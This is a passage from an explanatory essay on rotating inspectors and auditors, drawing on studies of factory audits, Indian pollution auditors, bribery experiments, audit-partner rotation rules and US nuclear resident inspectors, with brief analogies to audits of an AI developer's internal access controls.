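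Together, these tests make it likely that consecutive visits by the same investigator do some harm. Measuring how much would require an experiment that assigned investigators at random. The projected drop of 100 recalls a year is best read as what would happen if the whole association were causal.

### Supplier factories and the value of skill

Clothing companies and other brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labor, unpaid wages and fire hazards. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions a few weeks earlier.

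*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions this fire as a reason to ask what makes an audit reliable. The study uses records of 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest auditing companies did between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before found 4 percent fewer, or about 6.2.

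That is much less than the 13 to 18 percent in Florida, perhaps partly because teams often did the supplier audits. A team counted as familiar with the factory if even one member had been there before, so a familiar team could still include newcomers. Short and colleagues also allowed for the number of times anyone had audited the factory, which made a larger difference. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second. Factories may have improved or learned how to get through an audit.

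The auditing company chose teams based on languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader, none of which has an obvious connection with how bad a factory was. Short and colleagues still say they can't rule out a hidden factor, and that their data can't show why a returning auditor reports less.

The auditors' skill had a clearer effect. Teams found about one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. A graduate degree made no significant difference. Experience also helped, but its estimated benefit shrinks over time and levels off at roughly nine years with the company. All-female teams found 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams found 7 percent more. Short and colleagues suggest that women workers, who probably made up most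 of the workforce in many of these factories, speak more openly to female auditors.

In Florida, experience seemed to have the opposite effect. Inspectors who had done no more than 30 inspections reported 18 to 27 percent more violations than more experienced inspectors, even after Jin and Lee controlled for whether the inspector had visited the restaurant before. Part of the difference probably lies in the work. Much of what a restaurant inspector looks for is in plain view, so recent training and enthusiasm help a lot. In a factory, by contrast, a manager may have sent the child workers home for the day, and managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors learn from experience how to detect this.

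Replacing an experienced reviewer with a beginner could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether anyone is hiding the problem. A fresh outsider could likewise see the slow operations at Bristol but not the secret payments at Olympus. Rotating equally skilled reviewers avoids this dilemma but requires training enough of them.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Short and colleagues also found that audits yielded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for them. This is twice the effect of a returning auditor. It probably understates how much payment can affect audits, because even when the factory paid, the brand had nearly always decided who would pay and which factories to audit.

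From 1996, a court required polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

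Toward the end of the two-year experiment, independent engineers checked the auditors' reports at plants that still hired their own auditors under the ordinary system. They took new readings at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

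Many auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for real data, and an auditor known for honesty would have lost business.

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with these features:

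- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures came closer to the engineers' figures earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that hired them directly. The firms had the same technical knowledge in both groups of plants, so the false reports in the ordinary system did not happen because auditors lacked the skill to measure smoke or had grown too used to the plants to notice it.

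Pollution then fell as well, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest reports changed conduct where a bad report had consequences, but plants only slightly over the limit could apparently ignore them without serious penalty.

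The plants received all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random also broke up any existing relationships between auditors and plants, which may account for some of the improvement. There is some evidence on the individual changes, though. Reported pollution in the plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect pay. Firms that engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too.

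Replacing the auditor was not enough by itself. The old system already barred an audit firm from checking the same plant more than three years in a row, limited the number of plants each team could take on, and allowed auditors who filed false reports to lose their license. But a plant that had to change firms could hire another firm that wanted its business just as much. Financial auditors also usually depend on the company they audit for their fee, though they work under different laws and risk more if they are caught.

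### Bribes between strangers

Rotation might still weaken corrupt relationships, even if it doesn't change who pays. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation of officials in sensitive posts, on the theory that bribery depends on people who know and trust each other. This theory is hard to test in a real ministry, because nobody knows how much bribery there was before, and governments tend to introduce rotation just after a scandal, when everybody is more careful anyway.

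Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, therefore tested it in a laboratory in Bonn. Students played 30 rounds of a game in pairs, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. One player acted as a firm and could transfer up to nine units of play money to the other, who acted as an official and received three times the amount. The official then chose between an option that gave each player 36 units and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three units from each of the 16 other people in the session. Whenever an official accepted a transfer, there was a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

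An official who cared only about money would keep any transfer and then choose the honest option, which paid six units more. A firm that expected this would offer nothing. Bribery in this game depends on the official returning a favor, which is more attractive when the firm can reward the official again in the next round.

In Abbink's new sessions, a computer matched firms and officials at random in each round, whereas players in sessions from an earlier study kept the same partner throughout. The average transfer was 44 percent lower with changing partners than with fixed ones (1.65 units versus 2.93), and officials chose the harmful option two-thirds less often (in 14 percent of rounds versus 43 percent). Officials with changing partners were also less likely to return the favor when a firm did offer something.

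Results were more mixed in a later experiment, Špalek's (2020) *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, which studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favors. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players acting as officials returned favors less often to strangers in both countries, and German players acting as firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. So the effect on officials has been consistent across different versions of the game, while the effect on firms seems to vary.

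Abbink's computer could change partners every 2 minutes. A real official needs time to learn a new post, and the experiment deliberately left out such drawbacks. Real firms can also find out who the next official is and what the last one accepted. The size of the reduction in Bonn is therefore a poor guide to what a ministry could expect, but the experiment shows that ending a relationship can reduce favors without anyone having to inspect or notice anything.

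### What a new reviewer changes

A new reviewer usually brings several changes at once. The studies differ in which of these they can isolate.

Florida's inspectors worked for the state, and their fees didn't depend on the restaurant. Neither payment nor skill can explain why the same person reported less at a second visit, so the most likely cause is fading attention, along with some catering to the inspector by restaurants and perhaps some friendliness. In Gujarat, by contrast, the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms of appointment, pay and checking, so those terms made the difference, and fresh attention mattered little at most. The device plants are harder to classify. Investigators seem to have missed more as they became familiar with a plant, but the rise in recalls suggests that the relationship also changed how the plants behaved.

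The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because kitchen violations and false chimney readings differ so much. But changing who controlled the auditor cut false reports by four-fifths, while changing the inspector raised reported violations by less than one-fifth. Gujarat had far more room for improvement because its auditors were hardly trying, whereas in an honest system, inspectors' attention may be the main thing left to improve.

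Suppose an AI developer hires an outside firm each year to check who can use its internal models without being logged. If the firm's staff found nothing in the chief executive's office last year, they may give it only a quick look this year. Sending different staff would help with that. But if the chief executive chooses the firm and decides whether to renew its contract, the new staff would have the same reason as the old to avoid a conflict with the chief executive. A rotation policy could lead people to think, wrongly, that both problems were solved.

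### Whether more reported violations mean better detection

Reviewers who report more violations are not necessarily better at noticing them. Short and colleagues describe earlier research in which new government inspectors cited every violation they saw because they knew too little about the industry to judge which were dangerous, while experienced inspectors let harmless ones go. If this fully explained the Florida results, rotation would mostly produce longer lists of trivial faults.

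The Florida figures give some reason to doubt this. First visits raised critical violations by 17.5 percent and less serious ones by 12.7 percent, whereas nitpicking should have raised the less serious ones more. But the official categories are only a rough guide to danger. Florida counted failure to display the restaurant's license as critical, and dirty food-contact surfaces as less serious. Jin and Lee had no data on whether customers fell ill, so they couldn't check whether the extra violations affected anyone's health.

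Recalls are a closer measure of harm than the number of faults an inspector lists. A good verdict on a device plant was a stronger sign of fewer recalls when the investigator was new to the plant than when the investigator had inspected it before. This supports the idea that unfamiliar reviewers judge better. The evidence is indirect, because a recall can result from a design flaw that no visitor to the plant could have seen.

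In Gujarat, the researchers could compare a report directly with the truth, because engineers had measured the same chimney or drain within days. More reported pollution there did mean more accurate reporting. The engineers' readings also showed that auditors under the old system had reported too few very low readings as well as too few high ones, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring anything. Someone who counted only violations would have missed this error, since a very low reading and an invented one just under the limit both comply.

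Few organizations check their reviewers this way. It costs extra, and nobody involved in the original review has much reason to ask for it. A developer could do a small version by having a second team repeat part of an audit without seeing the first team's results, or by planting a few known faults, such as an unlogged test account, and checking whether the reviewers find them. Without such a check, a drop in findings could mean that the company is getting safer or that its reviewers have stopped looking, and its leaders will probably prefer the first explanation.

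## Rotating the partner who signs a company's audit

Publicly traded companies must have an accounting firm audit their yearly accounts. One of the firm's partners leads the audit, decides what the staff will test, and takes responsibility for the opinion that investors read. In China this partner signs the opinion personally. In the United States the firm signs it, and until 2017 investors usually couldn't find out who the partner was.

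US law requires the partner who signs a company's audit to leave that client after five consecutive years. With the FDA's inspections, it was hard to rule out that troubled plants kept the same investigator for longer. The legal limit removes much of a similar doubt about audits, because partners must leave after their fifth year whether the audits were good or bad.

The limit comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The limit covers the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work. After reaching it, both must stay away from the client for five years under the rules that implement the act. The profession's earlier rule, from 1978, generally let a lead partner stay for seven years and return after two.

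That earlier rule was a less drastic substitute for making companies change audit firms, as Winn (2014) recounts in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*. In 1977 Senator Lee Metcalf published a report warning that long service could bring accounting firms too close to their clients' managers. One remedy it raised was to make companies change firms after a set period. A commission of the accountants' professional body rejected this and argued that a firm could get the same benefits by rotating its own people.

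But changing the partner replaces much less than changing the firm. The firm usually keeps the same methods, most of the same staff and the same working papers (its files of tests and evidence). The partner also does little of the work personally. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) report in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that the median lead partner at six large US firms spent 293 hours on a client's audit, about 4.5 percent of the total hours for the median client.

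Changing the partner also doesn't change the firm's income from the client. In *Auditor tenure and rotation*, Lennox (2014) gives the example of a firm that makes $10 a year in profit from a client it expects to keep for ten more years. The firm has $100 to lose by angering the client's managers, but only $50 if it must leave in five years. If only the partner changes, the firm still has $100 to lose. Partner rotation might reduce familiarity, but it does little about the financial dependence that led auditors in Gujarat to report false readings.

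### The fresh look and the loss of client knowledge

Supporters of rotation say it brings a "fresh look." A new partner didn't approve last year's accounts, so they can question them without admitting a personal mistake. Managers who have dealt with the same auditor for years can learn what that person checks and hide problems elsewhere, but a new partner may choose different tests.

Critics usually reply that rotation discards knowledge of the client. A multinational may have businesses in dozens of countries and contracts that take years to understand, and someone who doesn't know how the company normally works is less able to recognize an odd transaction. Lennox adds that a limited term gives auditors less reason to learn about the client, because they have fewer years to use what they learn.

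Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, took a deliberately cynical view of auditors in testimony that Winn quotes. He said that they don't know where the problems are in their first two years and no longer care in their last one or two. With a five-year limit, that could leave only one year of effective auditing.

Audits should be best just after a change of partner and then get worse if a fresh look matters most, but start badly and improve if knowledge of the company matters most. A study that finds no change over a partner's term could mean that neither effect is large or that they roughly cancel out.

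### More corrections before and after a handover in China

Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audits in China using confidential data on audit adjustments, the corrections that an auditor gets a company to make before it publishes its accounts. Most researchers, like investors, see only the corrected accounts, so they can't tell what an auditor caught. According to Winn, corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year.

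A fresh look should produce the rise in corrections in the successor's first year. More corrections could also mean that companies had submitted worse drafts, perhaps to test a new partner, but it is harder to see why they would do so just before a handover whose date the rules had fixed.

A likely explanation for the rise in the last year is that the departing partner expected a successor to read the working papers and find anything the audit had missed. A newcomer's perspective can't explain it, because nobody new had arrived and the partner had by then known the client longest. If so, rotation changed how the departing partner worked, as well as bringing in someone new. That benefit depends on advance notice, because a partner whom the firm replaces without warning can't prepare for a successor's scrutiny. The same would be true of a safety auditor at an AI developer.

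Another possible reason for the rise is that a partner who is about to leave has less to lose from an argument with the client's managers, and might insist on corrections that seemed too much trouble before. Both explanations predict more corrections in the final year, so the Chinese figures can't distinguish between them.

### Auditors who planned to do less

Winn tested both ideas in an experiment with experienced US auditors. The auditors planned how to divide their time among several clients, then among tasks for one of those clients, and decided how large a correction to propose for an error in that client's accounts. Some participants learned that they would have to leave this client the following year, while others would continue. Winn also varied whether the client's audit was likely to be inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of audit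 firms.

Auditors who were about to leave a client planned to spend less time on it than those who were staying, and they seem to have moved this time to their next client. They also planned to spend a larger share of their remaining time on documentation, and a smaller share on reviewing the financial statements and talking to the client's managers. A successor in the same firm judges the old audit mainly from its files, so an auditor who expects that scrutiny may tidy the files instead of looking for errors.

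The size of the proposed corrections didn't depend on whether the auditor was leaving. This counts against the idea that departing auditors become braver, at least in this setting. But the participants were dealing with a hypothetical client, and disagreeing with a real finance director could be much harder.

When an inspection was likely, auditors planned more work, which offset the reduction from rotation enough that the net change was not statistically different from zero. A PCAOB inspector can start disciplinary proceedings, whereas a colleague who takes over the client will probably deal with a mistake inside the firm. Expected scrutiny may work better when the reviewer is independent and has the power to punish.

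In a questionnaire afterward, participants said they believed departing partners worked slightly harder than usual. Their own plans showed the opposite, so a regulator that asked auditors whether rotation makes them more careful could get a sincere but wrong answer.

### Thousands of partner changes in the United States

Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 US companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. The five-year limit forced 62 percent of those changes. The data included hours worked, inspection results and the identities of the partners. The researchers compared each client with itself over time and used several measures of audit quality because each measure has weaknesses.

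They found no average decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term. One measure was accruals, the part of reported profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid that year, which managers can manipulate more easily. The test could have detected a change as small as 0.07 percent of a company's assets for each year of the partner's term, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets. The estimated change was about 0.02 percent, indistinguishable from zero. The frequency of failings found in inspections didn't change significantly over the term either.

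The study did find one sign of a fresh look. Companies were more likely to announce a restatement, a correction to accounts they have already published, in the first two years after a new partner took over. New partners may have been finding mistakes that their predecessors had missed. Companies later restated their accounts for 17 percent of the years in the sample, so there were many mistakes to find.

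A smaller study by Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited looked at 171 partner changes that the US limit forced between 2003 and 2019. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that they found no improvement in the first year or two, and some evidence that material misstatements became more likely. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the extra announcements, because a new partner could notice old mistakes but miss new ones by not knowing the business well.

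Rotation cost audit firms money even where quality didn't change. In the first year, the lead partner and staff worked more hours for a lower fee. Gipper and colleagues suggest that a new partner has no relationship with the client to draw on when asking for more money, and that clients may use the change to bargain. Fees fell only where competition among audit firms was strong, and firms raised them again over the following years.

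### How a successor learns from the predecessor

Audit firms know years in advance when a partner has to rotate off a client. At large clients, they often have the successor shadow the departing partner to learn about the company and its managers. Gipper and colleagues heard that the shadowing can begin up to two years before the handover.

Their records of working hours support this account. At large clients, the total hours of all partners rose in the fifth year of the lead partner's term, although the lead partner worked less, so someone else, most likely the successor, was evidently working more. Successors' hours jumped in their first year as lead partner at small clients, where the researchers found no sign of shadowing, but not at large ones. The hours for all partners come from 2008 to 2011 and those for lead partners from 2012 to 2014, so the researchers couldn't compare the two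 at the same handover.

Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it may also weaken the fresh look. A successor who spends a year hearing why the company books its revenue in an unusual way may accept the explanation before it is their job to question it. Recruits in Union City similarly learned their working habits from serving officers. The studies don't compare successors who shadowed with those who didn't at similar clients, so they can't show how much shadowing weakens the fresh look.

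To keep both the successor's independent view and the departing partner's knowledge, an audit firm could let the successor write an assessment from the company's records before the two partners meet.

### Partners who leave before their time is up

The other 38 percent of the partner changes in the PCAOB data came before the five-year limit. Many had ordinary explanations, such as retirement or promotion, and Gipper and colleagues found no sign of unusual trouble before those changes. But unexplained changes were more likely when the client was restating its accounts, the auditor had warned about weak financial controls, or the PCAOB had found a serious problem with the audit.

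Some of these partners had probably done poor work, and replacing them was sensible. Others may have lost the client because they objected to its accounting. Gipper and colleagues give two examples of partners who were removed after pushing for changes. Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off the Enron audit, and KPMG took Ronald Safran off the Xerox audit. The statistics can't distinguish a firm that removes a careless partner from one that gives in to a client's complaint.

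A maximum term doesn't stop a client's managers from removing a critic early, as Olympus appears to have done when it changed audit firms. Preventing that would also require a minimum term, or a rule that someone independent of those managers must approve an early change.

### Why the Chinese and American results may differ

The Chinese study measures adjustments, which correct errors that auditors caught before publication, while studies of US restatements count errors that were found after publication. If a new partner persuaded a company to correct many small errors that would never have led to a restatement, the Chinese study would show an improvement and a study of US restatements would not. Restatements also become more common both when auditors miss more errors and when they uncover more old ones, so Gipper and colleagues examined the year of the faulty accounts separately from the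 year of the announcement.

Partners in the two countries also faced different kinds of scrutiny. The PCAOB checked some US partners' audits, and investors' lawyers, the stock market regulator and financial analysts scrutinized them too. If this already kept partners careful, the prospect of a successor reviewing their work would have made less difference. Winn's experiment fits this explanation, since the prospect of an outside inspection offset the effect of leaving. Chinese partners signed audit reports under their own names, so they may have had more reason to fear that a successor would uncover a public mistake.

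Five years may also be too short for a serious decline in audit quality to appear. Winn describes an Australian study by Carey and Simnett in which partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might go out of business. But Manry and colleagues, using data from offices of a US audit firm, found that among small clients whose partner had served more than seven years, longer service was associated with fewer signs of manipulated profits. No one knows whether quality would fall if American partners stayed for eight or ten years. Gipper and colleagues say their results don't show that five years is the right limit, because a longer term might work just as well and cost less.

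### Replacing the team or the firm

The effect of a fresh look was easier to detect when more people changed at once. In the PCAOB data, some new lead partners arrived with a new review partner or senior manager. Clients of these new teams announced more restatements, and the teams were more likely to have warned of weak controls in years whose accounts later needed correcting. But the accounts these teams approved were also more likely to need restating. The new teams may have been better than their predecessors at noticing old problems but worse at avoiding new ones.

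In *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied audits that two partners sign. They found a similar drawback, with lower audit quality when both partners changed in the same year than when neither did. Quality was higher with staggered changes than with simultaneous ones, and there was some evidence that it was also higher than with no change. The differences were mostly in the first year, and were smaller after a simultaneous change if an incoming partner already knew the industry. When changes are staggered, one signer remembers the client's history while the other sees it for the first time. This resembles the FDA researchers' idea of letting a colleague inspect a plant between one investigator's visits.

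When US companies changed audit firms altogether, the new firm at first charged less and worked many more hours. It was also more likely to warn about weak controls. But PCAOB inspectors more often found that the new firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Most of these changes were voluntary, and a company may change firms because it is already in trouble or has quarreled with its auditor. So the figures don't show what would happen if every company had to change on a schedule.

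### Europe's limit on audit firms

Several countries have adopted and then abandoned rules requiring companies to change audit firms. Spain adopted a nine-year limit in 1988 and dropped it in 1995, before it had forced any company to change. South Korea's rule took effect in 2006 and lasted three years. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks in 2008 because changing auditors would cost too much during the financial crisis. Lennox finds such explanations unpersuasive because governments said little about whether audit quality had improved or declined. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2013 to stop the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation.

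The European Union moved in the opposite direction with a 2014 reform. Federsel (2024) sets out the rules in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* Banks, insurers and listed companies must normally change audit firms after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four. A member country may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Partners must leave the audit after seven years at most and stay away for three. Long-serving firms got extra time when the law came in, but the last of these extensions had ended by mid-2024.

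Federsel examined whether the rules led to a fresh look by comparing companies' "key audit matters" from one year to the next. These are the issues that needed most of the auditors' attention, such as the value of a recently acquired business, and European auditors now have to publish them. The 2018 to 2022 sample included 6,103 annual reports by 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries.

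| Change since the previous year | Average number of key matters | New matters | Dropped matters | Average share that was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same firm and partner | 2.47 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 19% |
| Same firm, new partner | 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 22% |
| New firm | 2.59 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 37% |

After adjusting for differences between companies, Federsel estimates that a new audit firm raised the share of new matters by 18 percentage points, and a new partner by only 3. The results were similar for compulsory and voluntary changes. Staff, methods and working papers evidently shape what an audit examines far more than the partner does.

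But a new firm's different view isn't necessarily better. New firms dropped about as many matters as they added, and the lists don't show whether the new topics were more important than the old ones. Some of the difference may come from how firms label similar risks. The extra novelty appeared only in the year a company changed firms, but this doesn't show that the new firm quickly lost its outside view. Once a firm has published its own list, repeating it counts as no change, even if the firm remains alert.

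Studies of audit quality support changing firms less strongly than Federsel's figures might suggest. Federsel describes a study by Horton and colleagues on Italy, which has required listed companies to rotate audit firms since 1975 and also limits partners' terms. The study found that quality improved after a change of partner, but that changing the firm brought no further improvement. Another Italian study found lower quality in the first years under a new firm, even though the firm worked more hours. Research in the Netherlands found that people involved in auditing came to view firm rotation more favorably over time, but also suggested that first-year audits might contain more errors.

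The European Union also hoped that firm rotation would reduce the dominance of the largest audit firms. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains that it could do the opposite, because frequent contests for clients may favor firms with more money to spend on winning them. In Federsel's sample, 72 percent of the changes were from one of the four largest firms to another. A company required to rotate firms may therefore get a new reviewer whose training and habits are much like the old one's.

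Limits on both firms and partners can also leave some partners with very short terms. Italy allows a firm nine years and a partner seven, so if the first partner serves the full seven years, the second has only two left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* that clients whose partner had the shorter term received lower-quality audits. They had predicted this, reasoning that such a partner has less to gain from learning about the client, doesn't pick up enough of the predecessor's unwritten knowledge, and faces too little scrutiny from a successor. The last reason is surprising, because when the firm has to leave as well, the successor works for a competitor, which might be expected to look harder for mistakes. A country could avoid the leftover term by choosing limits that divide evenly, such as five years for each partner and ten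 for the firm.

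## Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant and a bank

An audit partner may spend a few hundred hours a year on a client. A resident inspector, whom a regulator stations permanently at a site, works there every day and lives nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used resident inspectors since the late 1970s. It recently had 119 of them at 57 locations, according to *Benchmarking*, an NRC staff comparison with other federal agencies.

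### What residents see and whom they tell

Resident inspectors tour the plant, watch maintenance and tests, read the operator's records of faults, and respond when something goes wrong. They also receive allegations and publish their assessments every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, describes their access as "unfettered" and adds that no other country requires at least two full-time residents at every operating plant.

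Resident inspectors answer to a manager at one of the NRC's regional offices. Under the agency's manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, this manager should talk to them several times a week and watch each one at work at least once a year. A resident who finds a possible violation briefs the manager, and may investigate further if managers agree and resources allow. Specialists from the regional office also visit to examine particular areas in more depth.

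The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company. To encourage it, the NRC requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the NRC also expects about 50 hours a year of inspection at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the staff can't predict (*Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program*, 2026).

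### A time limit that grew from three years to ten

Congress worried as early as 1980 that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff. The NRC responded mainly by limiting how long they could stay at one site. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) traces the early history of the limit, which the NRC has changed five times.

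| Date | Longest stay at one site | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Inspectors were hard to recruit and keep |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and experience for other NRC offices |
| 1997–98 | 7 years | To save money on relocation |
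| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The 1984 change followed advice from Congress's audit office, the GAO, which thought the NRC should check inspectors' objectivity in other ways and move people only when it had a reason to. Four years later the NRC went back to a fixed limit. Callan, then the agency's senior manager, wrote that rotation lets it see a plant through a fresh "set of eyes." But the same paper described plans to let resident inspectors stay for seven years, which would save a projected $1.75 million. The NRC (1998) then made seven years the standard because of "the realities of the budget situation."

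Commissioners gave a similar reason in 2025. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) voted for a ten-year limit because the seven-year limit made the posts hard to fill. The Commission's decision, which Safford (2025) sent to the staff in *Staff Requirements*, also widened the range of qualifications that applicants could have. Money or recruitment was the reason for every change except the return to five years in 1988, and the NRC does not seem to have measured how long its resident inspectors stay objective.

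The agency had already loosened the rule for reactors in 2024, letting managers assign the same person to several tours at one site, even back to back. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, investigated a complaint about an inspector who had completed a tour at one plant, spent several years on engineering work that involved its owner, and then become a resident at the owner's neighboring plant. It found that managers had followed the new rule. But another manual still set an absolute limit of seven years, and the Inspector General warned that the inconsistency could make inspectors appear to have conflicts of interest.

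The 2026 manual says resident inspectors at fuel plants should not normally return to a site, even after working elsewhere. This rule is stricter than the evidence from medical device plants would support, since investigators there seemed to do best when they returned to a plant after a colleague had inspected it.

Many residents leave before they reach the limit. Callan reported that 22 percent of residents left the program in the 1997 fiscal year, twice the share of three years earlier. If that many left every year, about 28 percent would still be residents after five years, 17 percent after seven and 8 percent after ten. At that rate, extending the limit would keep few extra people in their posts, though it would matter more when fewer residents leave.

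### Whether supervisors could tell

NRC staff argued in 2025 that ten years was safe because the agency had enough other safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The main safeguard is supervisors, who consider whether an inspector checks the company's information independently, supports findings with facts, and keeps a professional relationship with plant staff.

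A supervisor who asks these questions might well catch an inspector who has become too friendly with the plant's managers. An inspector who has sincerely come to see a worrying condition as normal is much harder to catch, because the supervisor can't review findings that never occurred to the inspector. Senior regional officials also ask plant managers for their opinion of the NRC's work on site, which gives a resident inspector who wants to avoid conflict a reason not to press those managers too hard.

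A week at another plant is a better remedy for normalization because it gives resident inspectors something to compare their own plant with. In 2025 the NRC gave itself a red rating for "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience." In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) attributes the red rating to that year's government shutdown and expects the rating to recover.

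NRC staff concluded that none of the other agencies they looked at was concerned about objectivity. In their comparison, the Department of Energy sets no limit on how long its representatives stay at a nuclear site, and most spend their whole career at one facility. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had advised tours of three to five years, but dropped the limit in 2022 because it cared more about keeping posts filled. The NRC is unusually cautious by comparison, but the other agencies' lack of concern is poor evidence that long tours are harmless, since an agency whose inspectors had all grown used to the same problems might not be concerned either.

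Officials can also become deferential without living near a plant, and limiting how long resident inspectors serve at one plant can't prevent this. In August 2019, people from the industry met privately with NRC managers and asked them to stop a series of fire-safety experiments on electrical equipment. A manager accepted their argument that the test procedures were inadequate and stopped the experiments the same day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that undocumented contacts with the industry had influenced the decision to stop.

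### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid, when it tipped to one side. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water, and engineers had not designed the liner for that purpose. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* calls the discovery a matter of chance.

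The water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks onto hot metal, it turns to steam and leaves white crystals behind. Dry crystals do little damage to steel, but wet acid can corrode it quickly.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* shows that the industry and the NRC had considered this danger and dismissed it. After a French plant found a cracked nozzle in 1991, American plant owners studied the risk and concluded that staff would notice a leak during routine checks long before it could seriously damage a lid. The NRC agreed in 1993 but encouraged plants to develop more sensitive leak detectors, which the plants never installed.

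Tests had already given reasons to doubt this conclusion. They showed that leaking acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate, acid would get through the lid at Davis-Besse in about 20 months. Workers could examine the lid properly only when the plant shut down to refuel, which it did in April 2000 and again 22 months later, in February 2002. Some people at the NRC knew the test results, but most of the staff did not.

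### What the inspectors saw

The corrosion had visible symptoms for years. Boric acid kept fouling the coolers that circulate air around the reactor. Rust and boric acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had to change far more often than usual. Thick deposits built up on the lid. During the 2000 shutdown, plant staff showed a resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid. The rust was a clue that steel was dissolving somewhere, because boric acid by itself is white.

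NRC inspectors knew about several of these symptoms but didn't recognize their significance or report all of them to their superiors. As with the O-rings, people had stopped treating a common symptom, the crystal deposits, as a warning. Plants of this design often had small leaks from joints above the lid, so people assumed the crystals had come from there and were dry. They saw them mainly as a nuisance that could hide signs of a leaking nozzle.

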